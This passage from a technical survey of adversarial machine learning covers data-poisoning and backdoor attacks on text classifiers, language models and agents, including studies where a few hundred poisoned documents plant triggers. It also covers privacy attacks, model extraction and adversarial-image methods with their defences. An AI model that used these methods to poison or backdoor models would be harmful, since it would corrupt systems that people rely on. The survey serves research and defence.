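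Kirci and Gursoy then put the trigger into the positive reviews that another model had scored as least positive. This raised the success rate on long reviews to 93.9% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. The same method had a success rate of only about 5% on long reviews against RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Clean-label results on one model therefore don't reliably predict results on another.

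An attacker may not need access to the developer's data. Many developers download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own examples. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) studies attackers who tamper with the pre-trained model's parameters so that the fine-tuned sentiment, toxicity or spam classifier has a backdoor.

### Finding and removing backdoors

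ONION, a defence against rare trigger words, uses a language model, which is trained to predict the next token of a text. The model's perplexity measures how badly it predicts a text, and a stray "cf" in a normal sentence raises it sharply. ONION deletes each word in turn and looks for deletions that change the perplexity a lot, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) points out that ONION has little effect on triggers that consist of an unusual sentence structure, because no single word is out of place.

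Other defences search the training data for outliers, try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, or retrain the model to remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that outlier searches work best when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data, and that reconstruction generally assumes a fixed trigger. They also cite a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. For example, if every review that mentions a certain director is positive, a classifier will learn that association just as it learns the trigger "cf".

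Tests of these defences often poison a large share of the training data. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) poisons 10% of the texts outside the target class, far more than Dai and Chen needed.

Certified defences do not need to search for triggers. One splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20 for "negative". Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, and an attacker needs at least 30 to produce a tie. However, each model learns from only a hundredth of the data, which tends to make it less accurate.

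### How much poisoned data an attack needs

Researchers long measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. For large language models, which learn from hundreds of billions of tokens or more, even 0.1% is a huge amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the absolute number of poisoned documents.

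They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

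The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and with 250 or 500 documents the increase exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When they taught a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

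If the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same as training sets grow, poisoning gets easier, because the attacker has more places to put them. But the figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

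Two studies from 2026 tested whether backdoors survive later training, and their results suggest opposite conclusions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a harmful command, then trained the model on clean data to act as an assistant. The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned and the more effective of two triggers, it worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model and 92.7% for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. In a single training run with the weaker trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it did so on 1.4% of prompts. An attack on a more complex behaviour may therefore need far more than 250 poisoned documents.

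Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, instead poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor, without any trigger. Before further training, a poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After further training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, and larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones. The two teams planted different behaviours, so it is unclear whether larger models are generally more vulnerable.

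Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set. About 3.4% of web pages had comment sections, 71.9% of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived quality filtering. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. The estimate does not account for any protection websites have against automated comments.

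Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably stop these attacks either. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on a model trained to reason step by step still worked after three more passes through clean data.

### Membership inference and data reconstruction

In membership inference, an attacker who has a particular record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a text classifier on letters about patients with a rare disease. Anyone who can show that a certain person's letter was in the training data learns that the person has the disease.

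The simplest attack works because training lowers the loss on the training examples. The attacker submits the letter with its correct label, computes the loss and guesses "member" if it is below a threshold, such as the average training loss. If the threshold is 0.3, a letter whose correct label gets probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.1 and counts as a member. The guess may be wrong, because some letters are easy to classify whether or not the model was trained on them. More elaborate attacks therefore train "shadow models" on similar data, with and without the record, and check which group the target model resembles. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks that need only the predicted labels.

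Data reconstruction attacks recover the content of training data. Model inversion, an early form, produces a typical example of a class, such as a recognisable face for one person's label, but not a training image. Later attacks have recovered individual training examples from neural networks, though under strong assumptions. One attack requires the attacker to know every other training example, and another requires access to the model's parameters.

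The main protection against both attacks is differential privacy. A training method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every possible outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. An attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the data can never become more than e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain that it was, which is 73% for ε = 1. In practice, developers clip each example's contribution to the gradient and add random noise during training.

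More noise gives a smaller ε but a less accurate model, so organisations often choose a large ε. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release, a value at which the formula allows almost complete certainty. Actual leakage may be much lower than this worst case, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend also attacking the model to measure it. Differential privacy does not reliably hide facts about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients from one ethnic group.

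### Model extraction

Model extraction uses queries to copy a model that its owner keeps secret. This is simple for a linear spam filter that reports the probability p that a message is spam. If the filter computes p by applying the logistic function to its score, the attacker can recover the score as ln(p / (1 − p)). A message with no words in the filter's vocabulary has a score equal to the constant b, and a message with one word from the vocabulary has a score of b plus that word's weight. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, the attacker can recover the whole filter with 10,001 messages.

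The copy turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one. A spammer who has the weights can work out the smallest changes needed to disguise any number of messages without sending further tests, so the mail provider sees only the finished spam. An attacker can likewise use a copy of a neural network as the substitute model for computing adversarial examples.

Neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a model with identical outputs can take too much computation to be practical. However, a copy that behaves similarly may be good enough for an evasion attacker to compute attacks on.

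Owners can make model extraction harder by limiting the number of queries, watching for suspicious ones and returning labels without probabilities. But an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, and Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters worked with labels alone. Differential privacy does not prevent extraction, because it protects the training data, not the model.

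## How adversarial images are computed

A white-box attacker looks for the permitted version of an image on which the classifier does worst. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact answer. Most attacks on neural networks apply the same formula to a linear approximation of the network, often many times. Black-box attackers cannot compute the target model's gradients, so they estimate them from queries or use the gradients of a different model.

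### The worst change to a linear classifier

If an attacker adds a change δ to the input of a linear classifier g(x) = w·x + b, the score changes by w·δ, which is w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker choose each δᵢ between −ε and ε, whatever the others are. Each product wᵢδᵢ is therefore at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches all these maxima at once by raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε:

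δ = ε · sign(w), which raises the score by ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

To lower the score, the attacker reverses the signs.

Suppose a linear classifier separates dogs from cats in CIFAR-10 photographs, and a positive score means "dog". It has 3,072 inputs with a mean absolute weight of 0.02, so the absolute weights add up to 61.44. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can shift the score by 61.44 × 8/255, or about 1.93. A photograph with a score of 1, which the logistic function converts to a 73% probability of "dog", falls to −0.93, or 28%. (The real shift is slightly smaller if some pixel values are already at 0 or 1 and cannot move further.)

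If all the weights have the same absolute value, random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only 8/255 × 0.02 × √3,072, or about 0.035, because its effects mostly cancel. That is 55 times less than the worst case, and the classifier still labels the photograph a dog.

The gap between the worst-case shift and the shift from random noise widens as images get larger. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, with the same limit on each input, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The typical shift from random noise grows only with the square root of that number. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and the same mean weight, the worst-case shift would be about 94 and the typical random one about 0.24. A classifier for larger images may well have smaller weights, which would reduce both shifts but not the ratio between them.

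### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but close to a given image x its loss is roughly linear:

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y).

The gradient ∇ₓJ now has the role that w had in the linear classifier, so the best change under this approximation is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method of 2014 needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. It changes each colour value by the full limit, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. Suppose a pixel has red 120, green 200 and blue 30, with gradient entries 0.003, −0.5 and 0.00001. With a limit of 8/255, the attack sets red to 128, green to 192 and blue to 38. It ignores the size of the gradient entries because, under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker gains nothing by changing one number less than the limit allows. In a targeted attack,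 the attacker instead computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the change, which makes that label more likely.

The fast gradient sign method is exact for a linear classifier with two labels. In 2014 it also worked surprisingly well on neural networks. One network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images from a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

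However, the fast gradient sign method has the clear weakness that larger changes to the image barely increase the error rate. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for limits from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. A sixteenfold larger change would have had sixteen times the effect on a linear classifier, so the method's linear approximation probably becomes inaccurate over long steps. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are significantly less linear in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions.

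### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this in 2016, and Mądry and colleagues made a version called projected gradient descent (PGD) the usual test of a defence. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
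3. Project the result back into the ball. Any number that is more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearest permitted value, and any number outside the range from 0 to 1 goes to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

In symbols, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. The attacker can run the whole procedure from several random starting points and keep the image with the highest loss.

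With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, the random start might move a red value of 120 to 125. If its gradient entry is positive for the next two steps, they raise it to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128. By then the other pixels have changed too, so the gradient entry may have turned negative, and the next step would lower the value to 126. The fast gradient sign method would have set it to 128 in its only step.

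For an ℓ2 limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. The projection then shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that.

Since the loss of a neural network has many local maxima within the ball, a single run of PGD may miss the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at very different images, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such methods, though they accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist. Later failures of PGD occurred mostly because researchers had run it with an unsuitable step size or loss.

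### Searching for the smallest change

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change. An attacker can instead search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The sizes of these changes across a set of images give the attack success rate at every limit, whereas PGD gives it only for the limit chosen in advance.

For a linear classifier, the distance from x to the nearest point on the decision boundary is |g(x)| divided by the Euclidean length of w. For the dog photograph, this is about 0.90 if all the weights have the same size. DeepFool, an attack from 2015, treats a neural network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of this approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

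Carlini and Wagner set up the search as an optimisation problem with two terms, the size of the change and a penalty for not yet reaching the target label t:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ).

Here ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the change. The penalty f compares the network's logits, its scores before the softmax function. If Zᵢ is the logit of label i, then

f(x′) = max( (largest Zᵢ(x′) among labels other than t) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

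Suppose the target is "cat", and the logits are 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and less for everything else. The penalty is 5 − 3 = 2, and the optimiser changes the image to reduce it. The penalty reaches zero when the "cat" logit equals the highest other logit. With κ = 0 it cannot fall further, so the optimiser then works only on making the change smaller. A positive κ makes the optimiser continue until the "cat" logit is κ higher than any other, which produces a larger change but makes the classifier more confident in its error. Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples to fool a second network that they had not attacked directly.

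The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the image stays close to the original and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

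They compared seven penalties and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was log-loss, which earlier researchers had favoured. When a network is confident, its probabilities barely respond to small changes in the image. The gradient of the log-loss penalty was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search was far too large later. Logits change much more evenly between the two images.

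The result also has to be a valid image. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel value as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and let the optimiser change v freely. They then round the values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Their changes are so small that rounding can undo the attack. When it does, they adjust one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. For an ℓ0 limit, they run the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time holding the pixels that matter least to the attack at their original values, until the attack fails if they hold any more.

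In 2016 the Carlini and Wagner attack reached its target on every image tested, even against a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The attack is slow. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) counted about 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes per image on an ImageNet network, compared with 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool. In their untargeted tests, DeepFool also found smaller changes on all three ImageNet networks, although Carlini and Wagner had reported that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones. Brendel and colleagues ran the Carlini and Wagner attack only with its default settings.

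### Estimating gradients from scores

An attacker who can see a model's probabilities can estimate its gradient by querying it. The simplest way is to query the model once with a pixel value raised slightly and once with it lowered slightly, then divide the difference between the outputs by the difference between the two pixel values. This takes two queries for every pixel value in the image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculate in *ZOO* that one full gradient for Inception-v3, which takes 268,203 pixel values as input, would require 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Their attack therefore estimates the gradient for only a few pixel values at a time, starting with those likely to matter most.

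In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) instead change all the pixels at once. They draw a random noise image u, query the model at x + σu and x − σu for a small σ, and multiply u by the difference in the target label's probability. They average the results over many noise images to get a rough estimate of the gradient. They then use this estimate in PGD, which does not need an exact gradient.

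They tested this on Inception-v3 with targeted attacks and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. With access to all the class probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624. With the top label alone, it succeeded on 90%, with a median of 2.7 million. One commercial image service at the time charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with all the probabilities and about $6,500 with only the label.

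### Searching with labels alone

An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns little except near the decision boundary, where small changes to the image can switch the label. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack therefore starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves along the boundary towards the original image. The starting image can be pure noise or, for a targeted attack, any photograph with the target label.

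In each round, the attack takes a random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original image, and then a small step towards the original. It keeps the new image only if the model still gives a wrong label (or the target label). If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the attack shortens them.

On ImageNet, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those of white-box attacks, but it needed 1.2 million queries per image on one network. Brendel and colleagues also used it against two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. These were harder to attack than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise.

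The Boundary Attack makes little use of the steps it discards, whereas *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the result of every query. HopSkipJumpAttack first finds a point on the boundary with a binary search between the original image and a misclassified one. It then queries many small random changes to that point and averages them, weighting each change by +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The average points roughly along the gradient, so the attack steps in that direction and then searches for the boundary again.

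With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, about 70% of the resulting adversarial examples were within 8/255 of the original. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. These were untargeted attacks on small images, so the figures are not comparable with the 2.7 million queries for targeted attacks on Inception-v3. On ImageNet, 25,000 queries were still not enough for targeted attacks to match white-box results. More recent work has reduced the number of queries further. *ADBA* (2024), for example, compares two directions by testing which of them causes an error at the same distance, so it doesn't need to find the exact boundary for each.

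Fewer queries save money, and they also make the attacker harder to notice.

### Transfer from a substitute model

Transfer attacks use adversarial examples computed on a substitute model and may need no queries to the target. The difficulty is finding a substitute that makes mistakes similar to the target's. The substitute may be a public network or one that the attacker has trained on similar data.

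*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes attackers who had no such data. They generated artificial images, had the target label them and trained a substitute on the labelled images. A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images computed on the substitute, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. The substitute's gradients were correlated with the target's, which helps to explain why the attack worked. Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had yet shown that this way of building a substitute worked on complex natural images.

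An adversarial image computed on one model is much more likely to cause some error in another model than the particular error the attacker wants. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), 57% of the targeted examples computed on a single network received a label from Clarifai that was irrelevant to the image, but only 2% received a label close to the target. For examples computed to fool several networks at once, the figures were 76% and 18%.

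Attackers can also combine transfer with a few queries, using the target's outputs to adjust the weight given to each substitute. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports such an attack on Google's commercial image-labelling service, with 20 substitute models and an ℓ∞ limit of 12/255. The attackers knew nothing about the service's model, and its labels differed from those of their substitutes. The attack changed the top label on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries per image, so limits on the number of queries would hardly slow it.

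In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 image classifiers and found that adversarial examples transferred better from adversarially trained models than from ordinary ones. This suggests that some defences make a model a better substitute for an attacker's target, so a developer who publishes a robust model may help attackers fool other people's models.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and found no standard way to evaluate transfer attacks, which may have biased comparisons between them. Many researchers do use the same test images. For example, *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) still relies mainly on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from a 2017 contest.

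### One change for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a classifier mislabel most images it is added to. To compute one, the attacker starts with no change and goes through a set of training images. Whenever an image with the current perturbation still gets its original label, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that alters the label. The attacker adds this change to the perturbation and projects the sum back into the permitted ball. After several passes, the perturbation works on most images, including new ones, so the attacker can compute it in advance and needs no gradient or query for each new image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites success rates of around 80% or more for perturbations whose norm is at most 4% of the image's. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which introduced the idea, also found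 that the perturbations carried over to other networks.

### Attacks through a camera

In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object that a camera then photographs. A pattern that works on one image file may fail when the light, distance or angle changes, and a printer may not reproduce its colours exactly. Attackers therefore simulate many variations, average the gradient over them and look for a pattern that works on most. They usually also restrict the change to a part of the scene they can control, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, and allow it to be clearly visible. Vassilev and colleagues list the best-known cases: classifiers misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs, face-recognition systems misidentified people wearing altered glasses, and self-driving cars swerved into the oncoming lane.

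### AutoAttack

By 2020 many attacks were available, and researchers who proposed a defence usually chose and tuned the test attacks themselves. A badly tuned attack could make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could make this mistake. They blamed in particular PGD's fixed step size and its use of log-loss.

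PGD with log-loss fails when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves every image's label unchanged but pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust. Croce and Hein showed that dividing a published defence's logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

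Their replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It divides the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, then negates the result. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first label correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5.

They also replaced the fixed step size. Auto-PGD, or APGD, begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image so far. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two existing attacks:

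| Component | What it does | Standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with log-loss | Looks for any wrong label within the limit | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR loss | Aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores | 100 steps per label |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that gives each of nine wrong labels | 100 steps per label |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help; uses scores but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

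AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds. The attacks were chosen to differ because a defence that stops one may do nothing against another. One defended CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with log-loss but 0% with the DLR loss. On a different network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

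Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without adjusting it to any of them. For 48 of the models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher, but the original test had used an attack that needed far more computation.

These results strongly supported using a fixed test. A researcher supplies only the model, the norm and ε, and so cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. *RobustBench* (2021), a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test, had evaluated more than 120 models by 2021.

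A fixed test cannot replace adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because researchers developed them against existing defences and a new defence may break them by accident. Croce and Hein likewise present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Classifiers that add randomness to their computations require a modified version, which averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out FAB. Researchers may also design defences that withstand only AutoAttack's four attacks, so *RobustBench* accepts results from outside attacks made for a particular defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also uses an ensemble but lets a program choose the combination of attacks.

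## Defences for image classifiers and how they are tested

Most defences for image classifiers take one of three approaches. They train the network to classify attacked images correctly, try to detect and reject attacked images, or "purify" each image, for instance by compressing or denoising it, before the network classifies it. Most published defences have failed against attacks designed specifically for them. The main exceptions are adversarial training, which makes a network measurably but not fully robust, and certified methods such as randomized smoothing, which come with a proof of robustness to bounded changes in the image.

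### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss under the worst permitted change δ to each image:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ ].

For a linear classifier, the maximum inside the brackets has an exact formula. In the dog-and-cat example, an attacker with a limit of 8/255 could lower a photograph's score from 1 to −0.93. Ordinary training uses the log-loss at the original score, which is 0.31, while adversarial training uses the loss at the attacked score, which is 1.26. Adversarial training can reduce this loss by raising the original score or by shrinking the weights, because the attacker can't lower the score as much when the weights are smaller.

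For a neural network there is no such formula, so training approximates the maximum with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current network.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and change the weights by one small step to reduce that loss.
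4. Discard the attacked images and repeat with the next batch.

Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which images are worst. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which states that, for smooth functions, the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input is also a gradient of the maximum loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to their networks, which are not smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In their experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

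The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method at a large ε, the networks learned to recognise the narrow range of changes it makes but had no robustness against PGD. The network also has to be large enough, since a decision boundary that keeps a ball around each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from unmodified images.

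"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, its accuracy was 45.8%. On the easier MNIST digits, with a limit of 0.3, accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack tested.

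Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much compute.

Longer training does not always improve robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy on test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, then declined as training continued. This decline, called robust overfitting, is one reason researchers often keep the best version of a network from partway through training. They also use more training images.

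Many recent networks are trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image plus β times a measure of how much the network's output changes under attack. A larger β puts more weight on stability and less on accuracy on unmodified images.

### Randomized smoothing

A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified methods prove that no permitted change to a given image alters the network's prediction. Exact methods search the network's equations for a counterexample, but by 2019 they had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes. Faster methods calculate bounds on each layer's output, but they sometimes fail to certify an image that is robust. These methods did not scale to networks large enough for ImageNet either.

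Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified a new classifier built from the network instead of the network itself. Their method works with any base classifier f. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in the image, records the label f gives, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier g outputs the most frequent label.

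Let pA be the probability of the most common label under this noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. Suppose σ is 0.5, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog" and 10% "cat". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

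The proof works because the cloud of noisy copies around the changed image overlaps the cloud around the original, so f's answers cannot change completely. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For such an f, the share of "dog" answers falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, so "dog" still wins. The guarantee ends at a length of 0.64, where the share reaches 50%.

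The proof holds for any base classifier f, so f can be a network of any size or design. It should be trained on noisy images, though, because ordinary networks classify them badly. The formula gives the largest radius that can be proved from pA and pB alone.

The exact value of pA is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to calculate a cautious lower bound on its probability, then set pB to 1 minus that bound. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is at most about four times σ.

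On ImageNet, one smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, meaning that it labelled 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Its ordinary accuracy was 67%. More noise permits larger certified radii but hides more of the image, which lowers ordinary accuracy. With more noise, certified accuracy was 37% at a radius of 1, and ordinary accuracy was 57%. With still more noise, certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3, and ordinary accuracy was 44%.

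### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate covers only changes with an ℓ2 length below R, so it gives no protection against a sticker, a rotation or any other change that moves the image further than that. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 covers an ℓ∞ change of just under 3/255, well short of the usual 8/255. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius does not cover a change of 1/255, the smallest possible, to every colour value, because that change has an ℓ2 length of 1.52.

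A certified label can be wrong, because the proof shows only that the label stays the same. The proof also holds when the base classifier f has a backdoor, so the certified label for an image with the trigger may be the one the attacker wanted. The proof applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so a developer who deploys f without the noise gets no guarantee.

The certificate is also statistical. With Cohen and colleagues' settings, there is up to a 0.1% chance that the sampling returns a radius within which g is not robust.

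In everyday use, g needs far fewer noisy copies, and a prediction from 100 of them took 0.15 seconds. If the counts for the two most common labels are too close, g abstains. It abstained on 12% of unmodified ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. But an attacker can stay just inside the certified radius and push the top label's share down to barely over half, so that g abstains most of the time. If a content filter lets images through whenever its classifier abstains, an abstention helps the attacker as much as a wrong label.

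### Gradient masking

Several defences from 2017 and 2018 appeared to beat adversarial training by a wide margin. In many cases they had only made the gradient useless to the attacker, a fault called gradient masking. The adversarial examples were still in the ball, but PGD could no longer find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways in which a defence's design can cause this:

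- Shattered gradients. The defence contains an operation such as rounding, whose gradient is zero, undefined or misleading.
- Stochastic gradients. The defence changes the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw may not work for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients. The defence runs such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

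Thermometer encoding, one of the defences in the study, shatters gradients. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The defence's designers built a special attack for these rows and used it for adversarial training. They reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.031, about 8/255.

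The new attack ran the encoding as usual to compute the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Robust accuracy fell to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network had trained against a weak attack.

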